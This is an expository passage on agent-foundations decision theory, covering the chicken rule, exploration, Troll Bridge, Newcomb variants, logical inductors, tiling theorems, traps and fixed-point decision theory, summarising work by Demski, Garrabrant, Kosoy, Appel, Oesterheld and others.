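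In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Hájek answers arguments for the thesis based on agency, betting, decision theory and the supposed emptiness of such probabilities. He also suggests several theoretical uses for these probabilities. In a reply, Vavova summarises Hájek's view as the claim that the thesis conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory, has absurd consequences and rests only on bad arguments.

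This debate is about rational choice in general. The following comparison with diagonal rules is an interpretation and does not come from these philosophers.

The betting argument doesn't apply to a logical inductor in the same way, because the traders who bet on the agent's action are not the agent. The agent doesn't receive their winnings, so their bets don't change what its actions are worth to it. The threshold rule also gives the agent a use for its probability of taking an action, which it consults before choosing. The rule therefore conflicts with Spohn and Levi's thesis that a deliberating agent has no such probability.

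An agent might not need these probabilities if its conditional expectations didn't come from a ratio. Kosoy remarks that Bayesians can more naturally treat a conditional expectation as a basic quantity, what one would expect after observing the condition. But a logical inductor has only the ratio, so it needs a probability for the action.

The diagonal rules fit a weaker claim, that an agent still considering an option can't be *certain* it will reject that option. The chicken rule and the threshold rule both enforce this, but random exploration doesn't. Even the weaker claim isn't true of every agent that chooses well. If modal UDT considers the ten first, it can prove that it will leave the five, and it still takes the ten.

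Askell considers a different claim, that deliberation *limits* prediction. On this view, nobody can always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent doesn't choose at random. An agent with a diagonal rule is almost an example. It is a deterministic program, but if someone convinces it that it won't take the five, it takes the five. It isn't a full example because someone who keeps the prediction private can still calculate what it will do.

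None of these claims explains much about the failures. In Newcomb's problem with a transparent box, the agent loses the prize because the threshold rule prevents it from staying confident that it will take one box. A program that takes only the full box gets the prize, whereas the loss would be unavoidable if every agent with a choice had to be uncertain about what it would choose. A claim about all deliberation also gives a designer no reason to make exceptions.

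### A commitment that pays without being carried out

The commenter on *Musings on Exploration* who discussed Löb's theorem also compared adopting the chicken rule to the transparent Newcomb problem. In both cases, what the agent would do in one situation affects how well it does in another. If the agent would take the five if it found a proof that it wouldn't, it can reason properly about the five when there is no such proof.

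A variant of Newcomb's problem makes the parallel closer. In it, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the transparent box only if the agent would leave the other $1,000 behind even on seeing the transparent box *empty*. Leaving the money then seems pointless, since the agent would go home with nothing, but an agent that is prepared to do this never sees an empty box. In the same way, taking the five because of a proof seems to waste $5, but if PA is sound, an agent that is prepared to do it never finds the proof.

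The commenter thought that the same reasoning seems to apply to exploration, although an agent that explores does have to pay. A simple calculation shows when the payment is worthwhile. Suppose that the agent must either explore forever with probability ε or never explore, and let w be the probability that it currently prefers the worse bill. If it explores, it eventually learns which bill is better, and from then on it loses 5ε dollars per decision. If it never explores, it loses $5 per decision with probability w, which is 5w on average. Leaving aside the losses while it learns, exploring is better if

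5w > 5ε,

or simply w > ε. The agent should therefore commit itself to exploring 5% of the time if it sees more than a 5% chance that its present preference is wrong.

This account gives a reason for both rules and a test for when to drop them. A commitment is worth making if it does more good than harm, including any harm from how others react to it. In Troll Bridge, the troll can punish the agent for following the rule, so an agent that considered this in advance would have a reason to give the rule up there. It would also have a reason not to explore a fatal action, because nothing it learned could make up for the harm.

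On this account, LIDT fails with predictors because it follows a standing commitment to explore but makes every other choice one day at a time. In Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that evaluated all its choices as commitments would take the five, because being expected to take the five is worth far more than the extra $5.

The commenter thought it somewhat plausible that an agent could need the chicken rule as a foundation and still decide, for sensible reasons, not to use it in cases like Troll Bridge. Here "sensible" includes following the chicken rule itself. Choosing whether to keep the rule raises the same difficulty as choosing which links to cut, because the agent has to reason properly about the option it will reject.

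### Whether an agent would keep the rule

If the rule is a commitment, an agent that can rewrite its own code must also have a reason to keep the rule. Benson-Tilsen had earlier doubted that the agent would keep it, and lists this kind of stability as a crucial requirement in *Desiderata for decision theory*. If an agent changes how it makes decisions, an analysis of the original agent may no longer apply.

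*Musings on Exploration* predicts that an agent would remove its exploration step as it matured. The step seems arbitrary, since the agent maximises expected utility except when it explores, and exploring could lead to catastrophe. Appel adds that AIXI, by its own beliefs at any time, expects its ordinary policy to do better than the same policy with exploration added.

An agent with badly wrong beliefs can have the same motive. Suppose that a misleading trader has convinced an agent that the ten pays nothing, so it normally takes the five. If it explores 5% of the time, it expects an average of 0.95 × 5 = 4.75, instead of the 5 it would get without exploring. In fact, exploring gives it

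0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 10 = 5.25,

even before it learns anything. It would delete the rule to save 25 cents per decision, when the rule is actually earning it 25 cents.

Benson-Tilsen describes the general problem with having an agent decide when to explore by estimating how valuable the information would be. If the agent reasons badly about that value, perhaps only exploration can correct its reasoning, but the agent may have trouble seeing this because it relies on the same faulty reasoning.

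LIDT makes the question harder because it gives each decision a separate utility. What the agent learns from one decision may raise its utility in later ones, but the calculation for the first decision doesn't count that. Appel thought analysing the question would require adding up utility over all the agent's decisions.

In reply, the commenter argued that an agent wouldn't remove exploration steps if it could recognise that they were useful. The chicken rule may be easier to defend this way, because an agent could see that deleting the rule would leave it unable to reason about the consequences of alternative actions. The commenter thought it unclear how the agent could make a decision without it.

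*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies tiling in general. In the paper, a set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. Earlier work mostly dealt with agents that act on proofs, but *Understanding Trust* sketches theorems for agents that use probabilities. Stuart Armstrong had already pointed out that Löb's theorem is no obstacle for such agents.

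Their simplest theorem concerns a version of UDT that chooses a whole policy by its expected utility. They assume that this utility depends only on how the agent effectively behaves, not on whether it rewrote itself to behave that way. For every policy that involves self-rewriting, another policy then produces the same behaviour without it, with the same expected utility. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

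This theorem only partly answers Appel. It covers an agent that explores because it expects exploring to be the best policy, but not the kind Appel had in mind, which maximises expected utility except when a separate rule makes it explore. It also rules out only a strict preference for self-modification, so an agent indifferent between keeping a rule and deleting it might do either. And it doesn't apply to Troll Bridge, because the troll punishes an agent for the details of how it thinks, which Demski and colleagues consider unfair.

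Another of their theorems is more relevant to a rule that limits self-knowledge. It concerns a version of UDT that chooses one action at a time and knows that its future actions will follow from its decision rule, but needn't know what those actions will be. Under the theorem's assumptions, such an agent can trust its future choices without being able to predict them. A diagonal rule often leaves an agent in this position, so the theorem weakens the suspicion that an agent would delete the chicken rule merely because the rule limits its self-knowledge.

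The assumptions are strong, though. Each self-modification may change only one of the agent's responses, and the agent must expect its future choice to be at least as good as the best option. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

They also expect that a realistic theorem about agents that learn will have to limit self-modification. An agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it can't observe all the consequences in finite time. Permanently deleting exploration would be such a change, and it would also leave the agent unable to find out that it had made a mistake.

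The theorems also rely on the agent being able to reason sensibly about taking each option, which diagonal rules are meant to make possible. The agent evaluates an option by supposing that it takes that option and calculating the expected utility. Demski and colleagues note that this supposition is neither a contradiction nor a tautology if the agent doesn't already know the details of its own policy. They say that logical induction doesn't yet support a suitable version of UDT for agents with limited computing power, partly because the agent has to reason sensibly about such suppositions.

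They conjecture that two further constraints would help. One would make the agent's expected value of a sum equal the sum of its expected values. The other, proposed by Soto, would make an agent that believes a general statement also believe its instances, including those too long for the market to have priced.

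## Can an agent reason well about its options without such a rule?

An agent that explores forever eventually takes every available action. Demski notes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that this includes any action that destroys the world. Researchers call an action that does irreversible harm a trap. Garrabrant gave a milder example in a discussion of *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), a post in *Embedded Agency*. Exploring may lead an agent to shut itself off, and because it has no reset button, it then learns nothing more.

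The chicken rule never makes a sound agent take a fatal action, but it gives the agent no experience and leaves it open to trolls. A theory without the chicken rule or exploration would need another way to give the agent sensible estimates for actions it doesn't take.

### Exploring less and less often

Density-zero exploration keeps the rule but applies it more and more rarely. The agent still explores infinitely often, but the fraction of days when it explores tends to zero. Suppose that on day n an agent takes the $5 bill instead of the $10 bill with probability 1/n, starting on day 2. In the first 1,000 days it explores about 6.5 times, at an average cost of 3.2 cents per decision. In the first million days it explores about 13.4 times, and the average cost falls below a hundredth of a cent.

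This makes exploration cheap, but it doesn't make it safe. If the five is replaced by a fatal action, the probability that the agent is still alive after day N is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N.

That is 0.1% after 1,000 days and tends to zero. As Appel argued in *Musings on Exploration*, infinite exploration guarantees catastrophe in a world with traps.

Exploring with probability 1/n² instead gives the agent a 50% chance of never taking the fatal action, but also the same chance of never trying a harmless action that it needs to learn about. No schedule of independent explorations avoids both problems. If the probabilities add up to infinity, the agent is certain to take the fatal action eventually. If they add up to a finite number, it is certain to stop exploring at some point, perhaps before it has learned enough.

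The agent's estimates can also suffer, because Kosoy's theorem no longer guarantees their accuracy if exploration declines faster than the agent's other estimates improve.

Garrabrant described a way to learn from exploration while hardly ever exploring. The agent has a private source of random bits and explores only if they come out in some very unlikely way. It also simulates worlds in which they did, and learns from what happens there. The method has to assume that the environment doesn't simulate those worlds too and reward or punish the agent in one world for what it does in another. Garrabrant considered this a poor assumption for an agent that is part of its world.

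### Exploring when the information is worth it

Appel and Demski both prefer an agent that experiments only when it expects the information to be worth what it gives up to get it. AIXI already works this way. It needs no separate exploration rule, because trying something unfamiliar sometimes maximises its total utility.

For example, suppose an agent can always take $5 and is considering an unfamiliar option. It gives probability g to the option paying $10 every time, and probability q to the option being a trap that pays nothing and ends all future income. Otherwise the option pays nothing and does no harm. If N decisions remain after this one, trying the option changes the agent's expected total income by

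5N(g − q) − (5 − 10g).

With g = 0.1 and no risk of a trap, this is 0.5N − 4, so the experiment is worthwhile if more than eight decisions remain. With g = 0.1 and q = 0.12, it is not worthwhile however many decisions remain.

That is sensible if the option really may be a trap, but an agent that is wrong to fear one never tries the option and so never finds out. Appel cites a result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter in which AIXI starts with a high probability that any departure from one particular sequence of actions leads to hell, so it never departs from that sequence. Appel compares this to an agent locked into a bad action by a rich trader, and concedes that forced exploration would solve the problem.

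A proof that such an agent learns therefore needs an assumption about traps. Demski suggests two versions of such a result as research goals for agents that use logical inductors. The weaker version assumes that the environment has no traps and that the agent is nearly certain of this. The stronger version assumes nothing about the agent's initial beliefs, and would show that only a belief in traps can stop the agent from exploring enough, provided it cares enough about the future. Kosoy replied that a no-traps condition is clearly sufficient in some related settings, such as when time divides into episodes and nothing carries over from one to the next.

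### What counts as a trap

Appel expected unjustified fear of traps to be a small problem in practice. Early on, an agent could ask a human to choose whenever it suspected a trap. Once it knew something about the world, it could usually find evidence without taking the risk. For example, it could learn about a full nuclear exchange from small tests in uninhabited places, or about a dangerous particle accelerator from experiments at lower energy.

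Kosoy thought this was too optimistic. If an agent considers every simple hypothesis, some of them will predict well until a critical moment and then predict wrongly. Earlier evidence can't rule these out, so the agent's past experience can't guide an irreversible decision at that moment. Asking a human at exactly that moment would still work.

Kosoy also argued that whether something is a trap depends on how one divides up one's uncertainty. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell with probability 30%, while action B leads to each with probability 50%. If a single hypothesis assigns these probabilities, A is simply the better choice. But one could describe the same decision as uncertainty about which of several deterministic worlds the agent is in. Each action is then a trap in some of these worlds, because it is certain to lead to hell there, and the agent can't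 learn which world it is in before it chooses.

In a more realistic example, an agent might be able to survive the end of the universe only by causing a controlled collapse of the vacuum, but the experiments needed to learn how to control it might destroy everything. No agent could be sure of choosing correctly. Kosoy concluded that designers should aim for an agent that chooses optimally given the designers' own beliefs, rather than one that almost certainly avoids every trap.

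Exploring for information removes the forced step, but it doesn't provide the estimates the agent compares. If the agent is certain it won't take the five, the expectation conditional on taking it is still 0/0.

### Counterfactuals that don't come from conditioning

Demski considers a theory that avoids this division by treating counterfactuals as basic. Its language contains a sentence C(A|B), meaning that A would be true if B were. He calls the theory permissive because it has one main axiom:

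if C(A|B) and B are both true, then A is true.

If an agent believes that taking the ten would pay $10, and it takes the ten, it must expect to get $10, so it can test the belief by acting on it. The axiom doesn't constrain beliefs about actions the agent doesn't take, so an agent can be certain that it will leave the five and still believe, without contradiction, that taking the five would have paid $5. It needs neither a chicken rule nor forced exploration, and always takes the action that looks best.

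The idea came from Eisenstat. Demski had long resisted it because he wanted to know which counterfactuals are correct, a question Eisenstat saw no need to answer. Demski later compared Eisenstat's view to probability theory, whose axioms rule out incoherent beliefs but don't specify how likely rain is. A theory of counterfactuals could likewise leave most of their content to the agent.

In this theory, a proof that crossing leads to an explosion need not keep the agent off the bridge, so the Troll Bridge argument fails. The agent compares counterfactual expectations, and its expectation for crossing can stay at +10 whatever it has proved. Further axioms might undo this. If counterfactuals had to obey too much ordinary logic, the agent would again reach contradictions when it supposed an action it had proved it would not take.

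### A bet against the permissive theory

Demski nevertheless rejects the permissive theory. He argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, someone can make a Dutch book against it, a set of bets that the agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss.

For example, suppose that in Newcomb's problem the small box holds $1, and the big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that the agent thinks it 50% likely that it will take one box. It expects the big box to hold $10 conditional on taking one box. But if it believes that its choice can't affect the contents, its counterfactual expectation is only 0.5 × $10 = $5. A bookmaker offers a ticket that pays 1% of what the big box holds, and agrees to cancel all dealings in the ticket if the agent takes both boxes.

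1. Before the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers it the ticket for 9 cents. Conditional on taking one box, the ticket is worth 10 cents, so the agent buys it.
2. As the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for 6 cents. The agent now evaluates its options counterfactually. The ticket would be worth 5 cents if it took one box, so it agrees to sell in that case.
3. If the agent takes one box, it has lost 3 cents. If it takes both, the bookmaker cancels the dealings and it has lost nothing.
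4. The bookmaker has also offered a side bet in advance. The agent wins 1.5 cents if it takes one box and pays 1.5 cents if it takes both. At a probability of 50% this is fair, so the agent accepts.

The agent loses 1.5 cents either way. The bets are tiny compared with the contents of the boxes, so they have little influence on the choice.

The trick requires the agent to use conditional expectations for bets before the choice and counterfactual expectations when choosing. The agent must also give the action a positive probability and be willing to bet on it. Spohn and Levi could object to this last requirement, since they deny that a deliberating agent has such probabilities. Eisenstat, however, came to accept Demski's argument.

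If counterfactual expectations must equal conditional ones, the agent should follow evidential decision theory. It then fails on Troll Bridge, which the permissive theory had avoided.

### Why the permissive agent may never take one box

Demski's other objection is that a permissive agent may be unable to learn from Newcomb's problem. Suppose most of the money in its market belongs to traders who believe the choice doesn't affect the big box. Another trader believes that taking one box would pay $10 and taking both would pay $1. If all the traders can predict that the agent will take both boxes, they agree that this will pay $1, so the agent learns nothing.

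If the agent seems equally likely to take either action, the traders disagree, and one might expect the outcome to settle their disagreement. The table shows the market's counterfactual expectations in dollars when the first group of traders sets the prices.

| Counterfactual payoff | Before the choice | After the agent takes one box | After the agent takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking one box | 5 | 10 | 0 |
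| Taking both boxes | 6 | 11 | 1 |

When the agent takes one box and gets $10, the dominant traders conclude that the big box was full and that taking both would therefore have paid $11. The other trader bought the contract on one box at 5 and sold the contract on both boxes at 6, so it gains 5 on the first and loses 5 on the second. If the agent takes both boxes, the trader again gains 5 on one contract and loses 5 on the other. It makes no profit in either case, even though it is right about the payoff of the action the agent takes.

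Forcing the agent to explore wouldn't help here, because each outcome leaves the dominant traders predicting that taking both boxes pays $1 more. Conditional bets would help, because the market would refund the contract on the action the agent didn't take, and the trader would keep its gain of 5.

Demski presented this as a problem to check and did not claim to prove that no trader could profit. Eisenstat at one point argued that the agent's beliefs were reasonable, because it might think the predictor pays $10 for experiments but wouldn't pay if the agent took one box for its own sake. Demski answered that no agent could learn the truth in such a world, but that this doesn't justify a way of learning that fails in the ordinary version.

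### Agreement in fact but not inside the proof

Demski's own proposal, the restrictive theory, still distinguishes counterfactuals from conditionals but adds constraints that bring them together as the agent learns. The two should agree in situations the agent actually encounters, so that no bookmaker can exploit a difference between them, but they may differ in situations that are only supposed inside a proof.

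This would be enough to block the Troll Bridge proof. Suppose that both the counterfactual and the conditional expectation of crossing are +10.

1. Suppose, for the sake of the proof, that PA proves that crossing yields −10.
2. Under this supposition, the conditional expectation of crossing is −10.
3. The counterfactual expectation doesn't have to follow the proof, so it can stay at +10, and the agent crosses.
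4. The agent has crossed because crossing looked best. The troll leaves the bridge alone, and the agent gets +10.

The supposed proof therefore doesn't make its own conclusion true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Since PA never proves that crossing yields −10, the conditional expectation also stays at +10, and the disagreement in steps 2 and 3 never occurs. One could define a troll that punishes any agent whose two expectations would differ in this way. Demski replies that such a troll would blow up the bridge under every agent that doesn't choose as evidential decision theory does. Evidential agents don't cross, so no agent could cross safely, and staying off the bridge would no longer be a mistake.

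Demski had not constructed a theory that meets these conditions. One option is to find extra axioms for the basic counterfactuals. Another is to use conditional contracts that traders can't assemble from ordinary shares. In the market described earlier, a proof that crossing leads to an explosion makes a share of "the agent crosses safely" worthless, which forces the conditional price to zero. But an indivisible contract would pay out only if the agent really crossed, so traders who sold it because of the proof would profit only if the bridge then exploded. If the bridge never explodes, the price can stay high.

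This means rejecting the ratio formula for conditional probability even when both probabilities are positive. Philosophers who deny that the ratio *defines* conditional probability generally still accept the formula in those cases. Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat also couldn't quickly work out how to build such contracts into a logical inductor. Demski admitted in later discussion that the idea sounded like a hack, and that the agent might still refuse to cross if the wrong traders started out rich.

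The version with contracts most likely still needs the chicken rule. If the agent is certain not to take an action, the market refunds every contract about it, so the price carries no information. Demski doesn't think keeping the rule brings back the Troll Bridge problem. In the original argument, only the chicken rule could have made the agent cross. With the new contracts, the agent might also cross because their price was high, which is a good reason.

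### Diagonal rules in less obvious places

Other proposals that seem to do without the rule also contain it. In the discussion with Garrabrant, a reader suggested that an agent should leave every action at least an infinitesimal probability and look for a proof of how its utility depends on p, its probability of taking the ten. Garrabrant replied with a problem in which two identical agents each choose a bill, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Since the agents act alike, one can prove that the utility is 5 + 5p. But if one can prove that the other agent takes the five, one can also prove that the utility is 5 − 5p. Garrabrant assumed that an agent with two conflicting formulas would take the five. A proof that both agents take the five would then make them do so, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

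Garrabrant saw two ways to repair this. The agent could respond to conflicting proofs by taking an action that shows one of them is wrong, which is very similar to the chicken rule. Or it could use a proof system that can't prove what the agent does, and the chicken rule seemed to him the obvious way to get one.

A 2023 proposal removes the halting oracle instead. The agent searches through proofs from shortest to longest, looking for a proof that each action yields some particular utility. If it first finds a proof that it won't take an action, it takes that action. The method borrows from the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who built a sentence that compares the lengths of proofs for and against it. If PA is consistent and the shortest proof of an action's utility has n steps, there is no proof of n steps or fewer that the agent won't take the action, because the agent would then take it. The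 agent therefore can't prove that utility simply by proving that it won't take the action and using the fact that a false assumption implies anything.

Nesov pointed out that this is the chicken rule. It improves on the early version that Slepnev disliked, because the proofs now determine when the search ends. But PA must be able to prove a utility for every action, and the guarantee can fail. Suppose a false value for an action has a proof of 200 steps that doesn't rely on refuting the action, while the true value has a proof of 1,000 steps. Together the two proofs refute the action in a little over 1,200 steps, but the agent has stopped at 200. It could search longer for refutations, but someone would have to choose how much longer.

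Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning developed by Kosoy and Appel, puts something like the rule into the agent's hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent evaluates a policy by its worst result over a set of possible environments. For Newcomb's problem, the set can contain one environment where the predictor expected the agent to take one box and filled the big box, and another where it expected the agent to take both and left the big box empty. An agent that defies the prediction in either environment receives the best possible reward, called Nirvana. With the original prizes, taking one box yields $1,000,000 in the first environment and Nirvana in the second, so its worst result is $1,000,000. Taking both yields Nirvana in the first and $1,000 in the second, so its worst result is $1,000, and the agent therefore takes one box.

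Modal UDT also assigns the best outcome to an action that contradicts a prediction, and then takes that action. An infra-Bayesian agent considers only the worst case, so it never chooses an action in order to reach Nirvana. The Nirvana reward instead rules out environments whose predictions don't fit the policy under consideration. This still uses diagonalisation, but no longer makes the agent do anything it expects to regret.

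### Testing promises

Oesterheld and Demski, writing with Vincent Conitzer, avoid estimating the value of untaken actions. Their agent faces a series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. A hypothesis likewise recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a bounded rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

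- Its estimates are not too high on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good grounds for rejecting it. It has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total shortfall between the promises and the actual rewards must grow without limit.

One can build such an agent with an auction. Before each decision, every hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, such as 1/(n·i²) in round n for the ith hypothesis. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity over time, so even one that has lost all its money can eventually bid again. The total allowance per round tends to zero, which keeps the agent's estimates from being too high on average.

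In the example of the two bills, rewards are measured in units of $20. The first hypothesis recommends the five, with a promised reward of 0.25. The second recommends the ten, with a promised reward of 0.5, but it starts with no money. After two rounds it has received an allowance of 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, so in the third round it outbids the first hypothesis, paying 0.375 and receiving 0.5. From then on it can afford its full bid, and the agent always takes the ten.

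A rich hypothesis that recommends the five can't imitate the misleading trader in Garrabrant's example, because no hypothesis in this auction can bet against an option. To win, it has to bid more than 0.5 for the right to take the five, which brings in only 0.25. It loses more than 0.25 every round, so a fortune of 1,000 lasts fewer than 4,000 rounds.

The auction has no separate exploration step, because the agent tests the winning hypothesis every time it acts. Nor does it need randomness. Oesterheld and Demski object to requiring random choices, partly because the usual reason for them is to minimise regret, the difference between what the agent got and what the best option would have paid. They give a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent that takes one box with probability p earns

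1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4

on average and has a regret of p²/4. Always taking one box earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25. Never taking it earns 0.25 with no regret. An agent that minimised regret would therefore choose the policy that earns least.

They prove several results about agents that meet the two conditions.

- If some option always pays at least a certain amount when the agent takes it, and a fast program can identify the option and the amount, the agent earns at least that much on average in the long run. A hypothesis that recommends the option and promises that amount always keeps its promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely often.
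- The agent learns to value an unpredictable option at its average reward. If one option pays 1 when some remote binary digit of π is 1, and another always pays 0.6, it learns to take the 0.6.
- Two such agents that play a game against each other can settle near any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this includes mutual cooperation.

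The first result implies that the agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is always right, and that it crosses the bridge in the first version of Troll Bridge without having to prove that the bridge is safe. PA is consistent, so every crossing succeeds, and the agent always receives the reward promised by the hypothesis that recommends crossing.

The guarantee requires the option to deliver its reward during tests as well. In Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor doesn't foresee every unusual choice, so taking the five doesn't guarantee the large reward and the theorem doesn't apply. The result about games also shows only that the agents *can* cooperate; other pairs of agents that satisfy the same conditions can settle on something worse. In the proof, both players follow an agreed pattern most of the time. When one of them tests a tempting alternative,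 the other plays whatever hurts the tester most, so the alternative yields less than promised.

In this theory the agent has no diagonal rule, but a diagonal argument still limits how efficient it can be. Suppose the agent used no more computing power than the hypotheses it has to consider. One hypothesis could then calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different one and promise a reward of 1. That promise would keep exceeding the agent's own estimate, but the agent would never follow the recommendation, so it could never test the promise. An agent that meets the theory's conditions must therefore use somewhat more computing power than the hypotheses.

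The theory does not solve the problem of traps. If a hypothesis keeps recommending a fatal action and promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to keep testing it, however many bad results it gets. Oesterheld and Demski designed their agent to maximise the reward of the current decision, regardless of later consequences. The agent's guarantees also hold only in the long run. With the allowance used above, if the hypothesis that recommends the ten were tenth on the list, it would need about 40 billion rounds to accumulate 0.25.

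### Actions as self-fulfilling beliefs

In *FixDT* (2023), Demski describes fixed-point decision theory, which reverses the diagonal rule by having the agent take an action because it believes it will. He credits the ideas mainly to Garrabrant and Eisenstat.

The agent starts with a view of how the world responds to its beliefs, expressed as a function from the probabilities it adopts to the probabilities that would then be accurate. It may adopt only a fixed point of this function, where the two are equal. Among the fixed points, it chooses the one with the highest expected utility. Suppose a robot's arm takes the ten with whatever probability p the robot assigns to taking it. Every value of p is then a fixed point, and the robot chooses p = 1 because that pays most. It can be certain that it will leave the five, because that certainty causes the arm to take the ten.

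The difficulty is how the robot learns that its arm works this way. Suppose that 20% of the weight in its beliefs belongs to a false hypothesis, according to which the arm takes the ten with probability p/2. The robot's overall view is then that adopting p leads to a probability of

0.8p + 0.2 × p/2 = 0.9p.

The only fixed point is p = 0, so the robot becomes certain that it will leave the ten, and does leave it. At p = 0 the false hypothesis and the true one make the same prediction, so nothing the robot observes will count against the false one. The robot also can't explore by adopting another value of p, because it would consider that probability wrong.

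Demski argues informally that an agent can learn fixed points that attract nearby beliefs, but not those that repel them. For example, if the arm exaggerates, so that a probability of 0.9 makes it take the ten 95% of the time, the results reward hypotheses that push p towards 1. But a fixed point that attracts beliefs may still be bad. In his example, a news network's forecasts of bank runs help to cause the runs. Each week there are about 5% more runs than the network predicted, so honest forecasters keep raising their numbers. The network could publish figures 10% below its honest forecasts, but viewers might notice and add the 10% back.

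More recent work on logical induction also treats actions as beliefs that make themselves true. It suggests that an agent whose richest traders keep it taking the five prefers the five and isn't making a mistake. On that view, exploration has nothing to correct, but the designer can no longer influence what the agent values.

Demski notes that the robot's false hypothesis is closely related to the trader whose bets the market always refunds. He thinks Oesterheld's auction is perhaps the best remedy for that problem, but has no specific proposal for combining it with fixed-point decision theory.
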